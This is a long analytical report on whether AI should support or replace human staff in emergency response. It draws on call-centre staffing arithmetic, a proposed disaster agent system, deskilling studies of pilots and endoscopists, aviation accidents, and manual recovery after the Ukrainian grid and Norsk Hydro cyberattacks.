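An AI call-taker can make a centre better or worse at handling a crisis, depending on how many human call-takers the centre keeps. Suppose a centre receives 4.5 calls a minute, each call takes a person two minutes, and AI can handle 30% of the calls. In a surge, calls rise by 40%, about as much as San Francisco's emergency calls rose on the day of the blackout. The staffing and AI figures are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any centre.

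| | 10 call-takers, no AI | 10 call-takers and AI | 7 call-takers and AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls that people can clear per minute | 5 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Ordinary day | No lasting queue | No lasting queue | No lasting queue |
| Surge | Queue grows by 1.3 a minute | No lasting queue | Queue grows by 0.9 a minute |
| Ordinary day, AI fails | Not applicable | No lasting queue | Queue grows by 1 a minute |
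| Surge, AI fails | Not applicable | Queue grows by 1.3 a minute | Queue grows by 2.8 a minute |

With ten call-takers, the AI prevents a queue in the surge, and if it fails, the centre is no worse off than before it had AI. A centre that uses the AI to cut its staff to seven looks equally good on an ordinary day and, while the AI works, handles the surge slightly better than ten call-takers without AI. But if the AI fails during the surge, the queue grows more than twice as fast as it would with ten call-takers.

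AI is clearly an improvement for a centre that cannot fill its posts, because seven people without it would fall behind by one call a minute even on an ordinary day. Lake County may well have been in this position. The risk is that the county treats the vacancies as savings and stops trying to fill them.

The share of calls that AI can handle may also change in a disaster. It would rise if hundreds of people reported the same explosion, and fall if most callers needed someone to decide what to do.

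### Disaster Copilot

The most ambitious proposal is Disaster Copilot, a system that would bring AI into the emergency operations centre (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025, *Disaster Management in the Era of Agentic AI Systems*). A language model, the "task planner", receives a question from an official, breaks it into steps, assigns them to specialised sub-agents and combines their results into one answer. Each part of the system overlaps with work that people do now.

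| Part | What it would do | Human work it overlaps with |
|---|---|---|
| Task planner | Divide requests into steps, assign them and combine the results | Coordinating the agencies' desks |
| Early warning | Forecast floods and fires from sensors and images | Watching gauges and forecasts |
| Risk analysis | Map the districts and structures in most danger | Drawing up risk maps |
| Situational awareness | Search social media, emergency calls and aerial images for urgent needs | Reading messages and updating the situation map |
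| Damage assessment | Compare images from before and after the disaster | Inspecting buildings, roads and bridges |
| Logistics | Decide where supplies should go and reroute them | Running the supply desk |
| Evacuation planning | Choose routes and shelters as conditions change | Planning traffic and shelter |
| Misinformation control | Detect rumours and trace how they spread | Checking reports before acting on them |
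| Knowledge retrieval | Find official guidance and cite it | Looking up plans or asking an expert |
| Memory bank | Keep past decisions, their results and unfinished tasks | Handover notes and the memory of long-serving staff |

Several of these parts address weaknesses in disaster response. A good rumour detector might have kept false murder stories from influencing decisions after Hurricane Katrina, and the memory bank would help officials who take over from exhausted colleagues. But while the memory bank could store a tug captain's telephone number and past decisions, it could not store the trust that made other captains follow his lead.

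Li and colleagues illustrate the system with an imagined category-four hurricane approaching Harris County, Texas. A meteorologist asks for the latest forecast, and the early warning agent predicts that rivers will overflow in the southwest. The risk agent turns the forecast into maps, which engineers use to place sandbags. When an emergency manager asks for the best evacuation plan, the system recommends routes and plans where to put food, water and medical kits. After landfall, a responder uploads drone images of a bridge. The damage agent finds the bridge impassable, and other agents automatically reroute rescue teams and supply convoys.

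Most of these systems support officials, who ask the questions and can reject the answers. Rerouting the convoys comes closer to replacing people, because the agents act on the damage report without waiting for anyone to confirm it. This saves time if the report is right, but a single shadow mistaken for a crack in the image can send every convoy down the longer road. A human coordinator might have telephoned someone near the bridge to check.

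Both the hurricane and the system's performance in it are fictional. Li and colleagues describe prototype designs for the sub-agents but report no test results, and they released no code or data. They acknowledge that the sub-agents may fail in conditions unlike those in their training data, which is a serious weakness in a tool for disasters. The task planner looks more feasible now than it did in October 2025, because general-purpose agents have improved greatly since then, but it would still depend on the specialised models beneath it.

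Li and colleagues propose introducing the system in three phases. In the first, the AI would only observe, while staff compared its forecasts with their own and practised overriding it. In the second, agencies would link two or three sub-agents and rewrite some procedures so that a high enough value in an AI forecast could prompt a decision about evacuation. In the third, the full system would become part of normal operations, and staff would leave complex analysis to it while they concentrated on strategy, ethics and local circumstances. Li and colleagues want humans to keep the final authority throughout, but staff who have left the analysis to the software for years will find it harder to tell when to use that authority.

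### Overloaded links in real hurricanes

AI has supported emergency managers in disasters, mainly by analysing aerial images. Data-Smart City Solutions' *How AI Helps Cities Manage Disaster Response Data* describes the work of Thomas Manzini, a doctoral student at Texas A&M University who has been a firefighter and emergency medical technician. He and his colleagues collected drone images of 21,000 buildings from ten disasters and used them to train CLARKE, a system that detects damage to buildings and roads. Responders used CLARKE in Florida and Pennsylvania during Hurricanes Debby and Helene in 2024.

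Getting the images to the people who need them can be harder than analysing them. A drone team may return with 350 gigabytes of pictures. At an assumed upload speed of 10 megabits a second, sending them would take more than three days. Sending them in four hours would require nearly 200 megabits a second, and the storm may have destroyed the local phone masts. During Hurricane Ian in 2022, Manzini's team used Starlink, a satellite internet service, and quickly overwhelmed the connection.

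Manzini therefore advises governments to consider portable computers that can run AI without the internet. A team that analyses its pictures on site can send a damage map of a few megabytes in seconds. The computers still need electricity, so the team also has to bring batteries or a generator.

Disaster Copilot would include a smaller language model on phones and tablets for the same reason. In the hurricane scenario, a rescuer with no mobile service says that he is trapped, and his tablet finds his position and places an emergency call. Li and colleagues do not explain how the call gets through without a network. The model could analyse a photograph of a blocked road offline, but reaching other people would still require a satellite link, a radio or someone to carry the message on foot.

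Call centres have a similar weakness if their AI runs on distant servers. When the connection fails, human staff must suddenly take all the calls the AI was handling, perhaps during the same storm that has doubled the number of callers.

Manzini's most surprising finding is that emergency managers in Florida, in structured exercises, would consider using results that were only 50% accurate if they arrived within a day. This is reasonable for some decisions. If software sorts buildings into five levels of damage, 50% is much better than guessing, and a rough map can show which district needs help first. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a bridge is safe to cross, 50% is no better than tossing a coin. The managers might also be less tolerant of errors in a real emergency, for example after a wrong map had sent an ambulance into floodwater.

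### What researchers have tested

Field trials like these are a small part of the research. *Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios* (Domfeh and Dancy, September 2025), a systematic review, covers 51 peer-reviewed studies and sorts them into decision support, coordination of tasks and resources, trust and transparency, and simulation and training. Nearly all of this work concerns AI that supports people. The review does not count how many of the studies observed a real disaster, but it finds that many systems have been tested only in narrow settings and calls for more real-world use.

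One clear example of AI used in a real disaster is AIDR, a system for sorting messages on Twitter. Volunteers label a small number of messages, and the software learns from them to classify the rest. After an earthquake in Pakistan, AIDR ranked a relevant message above an irrelevant one about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It gave people far from the earthquake a way to help without blocking roads. The system did not replace these volunteers, and it needed them to keep labelling, which becomes tiring in a long emergency.

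Other results in the review come from artificial settings. In one simulation, a drone command platform cut decision-making delays by 25% and made search and rescue 40% more efficient. A simulation contains only the problems its designers thought of, so it is a poor test of whether people and AI can improvise together.

There is even less evidence on full replacement. *Can AI Replace Human Stakeholders in Emergency Management?*, Shams's review of 27 articles and reports, found mostly concepts and simulations, and little evidence of what happens when automated systems take over work that people led. Few of the studies examined several disasters at once or a breakdown in communications. Shams concludes that AI should assist emergency managers because it lacks empathy, moral reasoning and the ability to adapt to context. That may be right, but the lack of trials weakens this conclusion too, because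 the reviewed studies do not show that an AI agent would fail to run an emergency operations centre, even though nobody has shown that it can.

### Relief for staff or a narrower view

Supporters hope these systems will give people more time to think. *Keeping humans in the loop*, by Kates and Martuscello, argues that automating reports and data entry can "free up personnel for more strategic and people-facing activities". Li and colleagues expect their system to reduce information overload by filtering updates. Emergency managers have too much to do. An assistant that handled even half of the questions Richard Rotanz faced in New York's rebuilt operations centre would have given him time for the unfamiliar ones.

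Sceptics who accept all of this may still worry that software will narrow the options people consider in the remaining decisions. A system that plans evacuations from road maps and traffic data will recommend roads, and it may never suggest ferries like those that carried so many people from Lower Manhattan. Officials who receive a complete plan within seconds may also stop asking colleagues for ideas. But software can also widen the options. DisasterResponseGPT, another system in Domfeh and Dancy's review, produces several plans within seconds for people to check, which may be more than an exhausted team would think of on its own.

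Software can also make an uncertain answer look definite. A road drawn in green on a map looks safe whether the system was 95% or 55% sure. Domfeh and Dancy describe experiments by Rastogi and colleagues on people who saw an AI system's prediction before making their own decision. When the prediction was wrong, people who had ten seconds disagreed with it 48% of the time, compared with 67% for people who had 25 seconds. The researchers suggested giving people more time when the AI is less confident, which helped further when combined with explanations. This is good advice for a damage map that a team can study for an hour, but it is harder to follow on an emergency call. An overconfident system would also give people too little time when it was wrong.

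The sharpest disagreement is over authority. Li and colleagues give the example of a headquarters that assigns evacuees to shelters according to a regional forecast, while responders who run into unexpected flooding send them elsewhere. They treat the resulting uneven use of shelters as a coordination problem, and a shared system could reduce it. But the responders improvised sensibly, because they could see flooding that the forecast had missed. A shared system would make their improvisation more useful if it reported the flooding to headquarters and updated the plan. It would take away their discretion to improvise if it marked their choice as an error or required them to get its approval before changing shelters.

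The people who set the rules in advance also gain power over those who act on the day. An engineer who decides which forecast will trigger an evacuation has made part of the decision months earlier, without seeing the storm. Setting rules in advance can protect a decision from panic or political pressure, and it is valuable when a warning leaves only seconds to act. It works less well when responsibilities shift during the disaster. Emergent groups form after engineers have designed the software, so they have no account, role or permission to enter what they know. An operations centre that relies on a shared screen would need a quick way to give access to a boat captain or a church kitchen that has started feeding a neighbourhood.

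For now, the evidence favours support over replacement mainly because almost nobody has tried replacement. Good support seems to depend on conditions such as having enough staff to manage when the AI fails and software that works offline. Kates and Martuscello add that emergency managers must keep the ability to do the work by hand. That takes regular practice, and a centre that bought the software because it was short of people will struggle to find staff time for it.

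## What automation does to the skills of pilots and doctors

An emergency manager who keeps doing some of the work by hand is trying not to lose skills through disuse. The best measurements of this loss come from airline cockpits and colonoscopy clinics, where researchers can see how well people perform with the automation off. Pilots seem to keep the physical skill of flying but lose some of the thinking that goes with it. It is still uncertain whether doctors get worse at spotting growths on their own.

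### Why automation may leave people unprepared

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, made the classic argument about control rooms in industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. She reasoned roughly as follows.

1. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much as possible. The operators keep the tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. They also have to watch the system and take over when it fails.
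2. Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. A practised operator brings a plant to a new setting smoothly, in a few actions. One who has only watched for years may overshoot and correct repeatedly, like a beginner, and cannot easily tell whether the fault or his own clumsiness is causing the swings.
3. It also requires knowledge of how the plant behaves. People learn this by acting and seeing what happens, and they recall best what they use often.
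4. The operator needs an up-to-date picture of the plant. Manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who responds to a sudden alarm has to act on very little information.
5. People usually have to take over when something is wrong, so they need more skill than usual just when they have less.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely intervene. Watching the system does not keep operators ready, since even highly motivated people cannot pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. An operator who keeps a log can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise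 switch it to manual.

She also worried that later operators would never acquire the skills of those who supervised the automated plants of her day, who had once run such plants by hand. Tests of today's veterans may therefore make automation look safer than it will be for their successors.

Some of the research she cites favours automation. In one study, pilots on autopilot planned less deeply when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, but more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency, perhaps because they did not have to steer at the same time. Automation can give people time to improvise, unless the automation itself has failed.

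### Sixteen pilots in a simulator

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft. All had learned to fly on basic instruments, but only two still practised, at least sometimes, with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows the pilot how to steer) turned off.

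Each pilot flew an arrival, an approach and a missed approach, in which the crew abandons the landing and climbs away. Their hand-flying held up fairly well. During the arrival, pilots without the autopilot or flight director strayed from one of 48 assigned courses and were more than ten knots off seven of 48 assigned speeds. When the automation was flying, there were no course deviations and four speed deviations.

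The pilots had the most trouble when only part of the automation was on. During missed approaches, they failed to meet 12 of 32 assigned speeds when they steered by hand but left the flight director and automatic throttle on, compared with two of 32 when they flew without the flight director and worked the throttles themselves.

The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate by radio beacons, without the computer that normally follows the route for them. None had kept practicing this. They remembered how to work the radio equipment, but many lost track of where they were and what came next. Four did not set the final course printed on their chart, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. Only one of the 16 made no such errors.

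Casner and colleagues also made instruments fail, after secretly disabling the system that would have warned the pilots.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed from their altitude |
| Heading indicator was off | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from their heading |
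| All airspeed readings were wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 came close to a stall |

Nearly every pilot noticed each fault, but many kept following the faulty instrument. Similarly, some of the language-model agents in the AGNI experiments recognised that something was wrong but didn't change their plan. When the airspeed readings failed, half of the pilots solved the problem after at most two stall warnings, while the other half had between four and 13.

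About every two minutes, except during the instrument failures, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors. The correlation was 0.56, so mind-wandering accounted for about 31% of the variation in errors between pilots. Casner and colleagues suggest that these pilots had stopped following the flight while the computer navigated. But with 16 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.8, and less able pilots may simply daydream more.

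Nobody had tested these pilots before their years with automation, and the experiment had no comparison group of pilots who had always navigated by hand. It therefore shows which skills are weak in pilots who seldom use them, but not how much each pilot has lost. An experiment from 1971 supports the idea that the skills had faded. Mengelkoch and colleagues trained people to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. Their hand-eye skills had lasted well, but their memory for procedures and other thinking skills had declined considerably.

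### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspected growths on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. After that, doctors worked with or without the AI depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

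The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4%). At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients. The margin of error for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

But this does not prove that AI caused the fall, because other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which allowed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The centres did 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the extra workload might explain the result (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex, but they had no record of how long the doctors spent looking.

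Two details in the study's figures add to the doubt. First, the same doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations with the AI on. That is also below the old rate without it, though chance could explain the difference. AI is supposed to raise detection, so perhaps the new patients had fewer adenomas or the doctors were more rushed. Second, about two thirds of the shortfall came from examinations by five female doctors, whose rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the male doctors' rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. People who do unusually well in one period tend to be closer to average in the next, with or without AI.

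van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, argued that doctors may have redirected their skill instead of losing it. With AI looking for growths, they might concentrate on exposing the whole bowel wall, which is harmless until the AI is missing or wrong. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had meant their work to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter.

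The closest thing to a rebuttal is a Norwegian study from June 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, performed before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The study counted the examinations that found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

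| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after AI than before it, but for the experienced doctors the margin of error allows a fall to roughly 23%, which is not much smaller than the Polish one. Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, and suggest that any loss may disappear once the AI is gone. If so, doctors at a hospital that gives up AI for good could recover their old habits, but doctors whose AI fails overnight would have no time to do so, and the Polish arrangement is closer to a sudden failure.

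A Japanese hospital had a similar arrangement, with AI in half of its examination rooms. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) followed its doctors for three years and found no decline in their performance in examinations without AI. But doctors may improve over that time, which could hide a small loss of skill from using AI.

The largest study does not settle the question either. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) compared American veterans' hospitals that had received AI with others that had not yet done so. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% where AI was available and fell slightly elsewhere. The data did not record whether the AI was on in a given examination, so the study could not measure how well doctors did without it. According to GI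 & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, a quarter of the 124 doctors surveyed worried about relying on the AI too much.

Even if AI did cause the whole fall in detection in Poland, it could still be worth having. If it raises detection by 4.2 points when it is on and lowers it by 6 points when it is off, patients benefit on average as long as it is on for at least 59% of examinations. But they would be worse off whenever a power cut or cyberattack turned off the AI in every room, which is when a hospital most needs its doctors' own skill.

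*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, October 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, treats the Polish result as an early signal from a single study with a weak design. That seems right. It is plausible that doctors lose colonoscopy skills through disuse, but the evidence is weaker than it is for pilots, and neither the doctors nor the pilots studied had to invent anything.

### Air France 447 and United 232

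Two crashes are often used to illustrate the risks. On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice blocked the tubes that measure its airspeed. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's account of the final report by the BEA, France's accident investigator, the flight control system rejected the unreliable data, disconnected the autopilot and automatic throttle, and switched to a mode with fewer protections against dangerous manoeuvres. The captain had left the cockpit, so two startled copilots had to fly by hand.

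The copilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed until it stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. Neither copilot called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. The aircraft fell into the Atlantic within four and a half minutes of when the trouble began, and all 228 people on board died.

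This fits Bainbridge's argument closely, because the automation handed a difficult problem to people with little time to understand it. It is a less clear example of skill lost through disuse. AVweb adds that neither copilot had been trained to fly by hand at high altitude or with doubtful airspeed readings, so they may never have had the skill. They also did not need to improvise, because a procedure existed. In Casner's similar test, 15 of the 16 pilots also came close to a stall, but 14 lowered the nose at the first warning, though they were in a simulator and faced no danger.

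Better automation might have saved the flight too. The standard response to unreliable airspeed is to hold a known nose angle and engine power, which a computer could do until the readings returned.

On 19 July 1989, the tail engine of United Airlines Flight 232, a DC-10, broke apart in flight. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 1990) found that the debris disabled all three hydraulic systems, which powered the flight controls. Captain Al Haynes and his crew could not move the rudder or any other control surface on the wings and tail, and they had no procedure for this failure.

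They steered with the two remaining engines, as Aerossurance's *19 July 1989* describes. More thrust on one side turned the aircraft towards the other, and more thrust on both sides raised the nose. The engines responded slowly, and the aircraft kept rising and sinking in long waves. Dennis Fitch, a United flight instructor who was travelling as a passenger, came forward and took over the throttles so the others could work on the rest of the problem. He had reportedly tried steering a simulator this way after a Japanese airliner lost its hydraulics in 1985. About 45 minutes after the engine failed, they reached the airport at Sioux City, Iowa, where the aircraft hit the ground hard and broke up. Of the 296 people on board, 111 died.

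In *Case Study United Airlines 232*, the retired pilot James Albright credits a decade of training at United in crew resource management, which teaches crews to share information and use everyone's knowledge. Fitch's part in the landing supports this, because a captain who insisted on handling everything himself might have left him in his seat. As on the boats in New York harbour, the improvisation depended partly on accepting help from someone who happened to be there.

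The two emergencies were too different for these flights to show that older pilots could improvise and newer ones cannot. The United crew had ten times as long to act and could see at once that the controls were dead, while the Air France crew had contradictory readings in the dark. Bainbridge noted that people are impressive problem solvers when they have time, but less effective when rushed.

### How NASA automated the crew's idea

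After the crash, the American investigators had other DC-10 pilots try to land in a simulator without working flight controls. The pilots could keep the simulated plane in the air but could not land it reliably, and the NTSB concluded that airlines could not usefully train crews for this.

Bill Burcham, an engineer at NASA's Dryden Flight Research Center in California, led a team that gave the task to a computer. The pilot chose the direction and how steeply to climb or descend, and the computer adjusted the thrust of each engine. By making small corrections early, it could suppress the slow rising and sinking that made manual landings dangerous. Test pilots used the system to land an F-15 fighter in April 1993 and an MD-11, an airliner developed from the DC-10, in August 1995.

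This is good evidence for the opposing case about AI. People found a crude solution in an emergency, and engineers then automated it so that a machine could do it better than any crew. A machine does not lose such a skill through disuse, and a manufacturer can copy it to every aircraft with suitable engines. Engineers could do the same with other improvisations, such as ways of clearing a junction during a blackout.

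However, the computer version came years after the crew improvised theirs. Engineers learned from Flight 232 that the problem was real and partly solvable. They might have worked on it anyway after the Japanese accident, but without someone on board who could improvise, nobody would have shown that a crippled DC-10 could reach a runway.

The airlines also did not adopt NASA's system, which could use engine thrust to steer and land an aircraft. In November 2003, a missile hit a DHL cargo Airbus that had just left Baghdad and knocked out its hydraulics. The aircraft did not have the system, so the three crew members steered by working the throttles themselves, and they landed safely.

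### Whether faded skills mean less improvisation

The experiments tested pilots and doctors on tasks they had learned. A pilot who forgets which heading to fly after a missed approach might still think of steering with the engines. To conclude that improvisation fades along with learned skills, we must also assume that people improvise with the same knowledge they use in routine work.

Bainbridge gives a reason to believe this. She says operators work out what to try from their understanding of how a process behaves, so they can devise a successful new strategy only if they know the process well. This matches Wachtendorf and Kendra's comparison with jazz musicians, who need a large repertoire to improvise. It also fits Flight 232, since a crew would be unlikely to think of steering with thrust without knowing what thrust does to an aircraft.

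But some skills matter more than others in an emergency. A doctor who spots fewer small growths may be just as good at stopping unexpected bleeding. The decline in thinking skills among Casner's pilots is more worrying, because knowing where you are and checking a suspicious reading are useful in almost any emergency. Long practice can also strengthen habits that are harmful in a new situation.

The usual scoring can count improvisation as failure. Casner and colleagues reasonably recorded a deviation when a pilot strayed from an assigned altitude, but in an unfamiliar emergency, leaving that altitude may be the best response. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that engineers tend to treat variation in how people work as a liability, although training, procedures and automation all depend on it.

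A better test would give people a problem for which they have no procedure and judge them by the outcome. Researchers could adapt the AGNI method, which breaks one assumption behind a familiar task, for pilots in a simulator:

- Divide pilots at random into two groups, and have one do much more hand-flying than the other for a year.
- Test both groups on familiar tasks and on faults they have never seen, so that loss of skill and loss of improvisation can be told apart.
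- Record whether each pilot notices the problem, questions the obvious explanation, tries something new and drops it if it fails.
- Use each fault only once per pilot, and keep it secret, because it stops being a surprise when pilots talk about it.
- Give AI agents the same faults and the same amount of time.

Such an experiment would have to be large. If half of one group and 35% of the other solved a new problem, researchers would need about 170 pilots per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Casner and colleagues tested 16 pilots in all. A cheaper first step would be to disable the hydraulics in a simulated DC-10 and see whether an AI agent works out by itself that it can control the plane with the throttles. An agent trained on accounts of Flight 232 would have an advantage, so faults that nobody has written about would be more informative.

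### What practice can repair

Bainbridge's simplest remedy was to let operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift. If that was impractical, she wanted them to practise on simulators. The same advice could apply to plant staff who may have to return to manual work after a cyberattack.

For pilots, required hand-flying would probably help most if it included navigation and fault-finding. Eleven of the 16 pilots Casner and colleagues studied already flew with the autopilot off at least sometimes, but they left on the flight director, which showed them how to steer. Casner and colleagues doubt that this maintains instrument skills. They recommend some practice without the flight director and more frequent practice of the thinking skills, possibly on ordinary computers. They did not test these recommendations. In most phases of flight, they found no significant link between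 recent hand-flying and performance, but a modest benefit would be hard to detect with only 16 pilots.

Seven of the pilots said that their airline's refresher training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings, but they did no better than the others on any of the three faults. Casner and colleagues suspect that the training covers a few familiar failures, so pilots learn to recognise those rather than to investigate. Bainbridge had foreseen this problem and recommended teaching general strategies, because nobody can simulate an unknown fault. She thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them for their intelligence.

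Some evidence suggests that less predictable training works better. In 2018, Landman and colleagues had 20 pilots practise handling faults in a simulator. Half had predictable sessions, and the other half, whose sessions were more varied and less predictable, did better in a later surprise test. Both groups had learned the principles needed for the test, so it measured how well they applied their knowledge to an unexpected problem. That is close to improvisation, but requires less of it than steering a DC-10 by its engines. AI agents also performed better on altered tasks after training on surprises, mainly when the new surprises resembled the old ones.

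In medicine, van de Sande and colleagues propose regular work or simulation with the AI off, and separate records of how well doctors perform with and without it. The records would cost little and could show whether doctors' skills have declined. But if AI raises detection by 4.2 percentage points, a doctor who does ten examinations a month without it will miss adenomas in about five patients a year that the AI would have helped to find. Practising on recorded examinations would avoid this, though doctors cannot learn where to point the camera from a recording.

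Warning people about AI's mistakes is even easier, but it may not be enough. Sánchez cites a trial in which doctors trained in AI literacy were still misled by a model's wrong advice.

Casner and colleagues stress that the pilots they studied kept their hand-flying skills because they had learned them thoroughly early in their careers, and that the results may not hold if airlines cut back on that training. A refresher course can only restore skills a pilot once had, so a pilot who has never navigated without a computer needs the original course, and the airline needs an instructor who still remembers how to teach it.

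## Keeping infrastructure operable by hand

Companies cannot predict when attackers will disable their computers, as happened to three Ukrainian power companies in 2015 and the Norwegian aluminium producer Norsk Hydro in 2019. People took over by hand, relying mostly on knowledge and resources that were by-products of ordinary jobs, past or present. If AI agents take over those jobs, companies will have to pay for a manual fallback separately or go without one.

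### The attack on Ukraine's grid

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, operators at a power company in western Ukraine saw their cursors move by themselves. Intruders had taken over the workstations and were opening circuit breakers, the substation switches that connect or cut off the supply. They attacked three regional companies within half an hour, and about 225,000 customers lost power, according to CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert based on American officials' interviews with the staff.

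The fullest industry account is SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by a cybersecurity training organisation and the North American electricity industry's centre for sharing security information. The intruders had apparently been in the companies' networks for more than six months. They had prepared ways to slow down the repairs as well as to cause the blackout:

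- They locked operators out of their workstations and wiped computers.
- They overwrote the software in devices that carry commands to the substations, so that even a repaired control room could not close the breakers.
- They set backup power supplies for some of the companies' own equipment to switch off.
- They flooded a call centre with thousands of calls, which kept customers from reporting that their power was out.

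Field staff went to the substations, switched them from automatic to manual mode and closed the breakers themselves. SANS reported in January 2016 that all customers had power again within three to six hours. One of the companies, Kyivoblenergo, reconnected its 80,000 affected customers about three and a half hours after the intrusion began.

Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) puts the number of substations at more than 50, while SANS and E-ISAC counted at least 27 and thought the true number was higher. The larger count is more plausible because Kyivoblenergo alone had reported 30. More than two months later, the companies were still operating their substations by hand because they could not control the breakers remotely.

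The crews succeeded partly because people could still work the breakers on site, the companies had staff close enough to reach them, and the intruders had left the heavy equipment intact. A pilot who loses the automation has to keep flying by hand, but a local grid keeps delivering power without its control system unless something opens a breaker. Staff could therefore restore the supply first and repair the computers later.

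SANS warned that utilities which rely more on automation may be unable to restore large parts of their systems by hand. The Ukrainian companies were automated enough for an intruder to open many breakers remotely, which SANS and E-ISAC thought made them attractive targets. But they also had manual controls and crews who could use them.

The speed of restoring power by hand depends heavily on the number of crews. If a crew needs 90 minutes to reach a substation and switch it on, 13 crews could restore 50 substations within six hours, but four crews would need more than 19. A company that had cut its field staff because remote switching made most visits unnecessary would still restore power, but perhaps not until the next day.

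This case supports the second step of the argument about AI agents, that some improvisation depends on operators. Neighbours can dig people out of collapsed buildings, but they cannot enter a high-voltage substation and safely close a breaker. The crews did not have to be very inventive, however, because they were restoring a lost capacity, which Wachtendorf calls reproductive improvisation, and closing a breaker was probably familiar to them. SANS and E-ISAC also note that the outage was small by national standards. The same crews might have failed if the intruders had destroyed transformers or blacked out half the country.

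### Norsk Hydro's factories

Early on 19 March 2019, ransomware began locking files on Norsk Hydro's computers. Ransomware is malicious software that makes files unreadable until the victim pays. The company had about 35,000 employees in 40 countries, according to *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency* (Briggs, 2019), an article for Microsoft, which helped with the recovery. Hydro refused to pay, shut down its network and started rebuilding its systems from backups. Executives handwrote warnings not to switch on computers and sent photographs of them to plant managers, who had local print shops turn them into signs for employees.

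A week later, Hydro (2019) published an update on each part of the business.

| Business area | Production on 26 March 2019 |
|---|---|
| Energy | Normal |
| Bauxite and alumina (raw materials) | Normal |
| Primary metal (smelters) | Normal, with more manual work |
| Rolled products | Normal, with more manual work |
| Extruded Solutions, three units | 70–80% of the usual rate |
| Extruded Solutions, Building Systems | Almost at a standstill |

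Two Hydro managers explained some of these differences in *Ransomware taught key lessons*, an article in the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's journal. Norwegian emergency regulations required the hydropower stations to have systems separate from the company's IT, so they escaped the attack. Most factories could also keep producing at first, because their machines did not depend directly on the shared IT platform. But these factories had lost their customer lists and order books.

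This probably explains why the extrusion plants suffered most. A smelter makes metal in a continuous process, whereas an extrusion plant presses aluminium into shapes that particular customers have ordered, so workers who can run the press by hand still need to know what to make. BusinessLIVE's *Norsk Hydro cyberattack highlights the crucial role of technology* (2019) reports that the finance chief, Eivind Kallevik, said the critical task was to find the orders and the recipes for fulfilling them.

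The plant at Lichtervelde in Belgium had that information on paper. Its sales manager distrusted the IT system, so every Monday morning he printed all the orders and put them in a ring binder. The attack came on a Tuesday, and according to Hydro's *Employees find creative solutions in response to cyber attack*, his printout was only hours old when the company discovered the problem. The timing was partly lucky, since by Friday the binder would have been four days out of date. The plant built a complete manual system around the printout and carried on almost as usual. Elsewhere, staff searched wastepaper baskets for customer data that might have been printed and thrown away.

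At other plants, some machines had been "so thoroughly automated" that no current employee had ever run them manually, according to Halvor Molland, Hydro's head of communications. Retired workers came back and showed the staff how. Briggs adds that pensioners who remembered the old paper system also volunteered. Bainbridge had worried in 1983 that automation would leave plants without people who could run them by hand.

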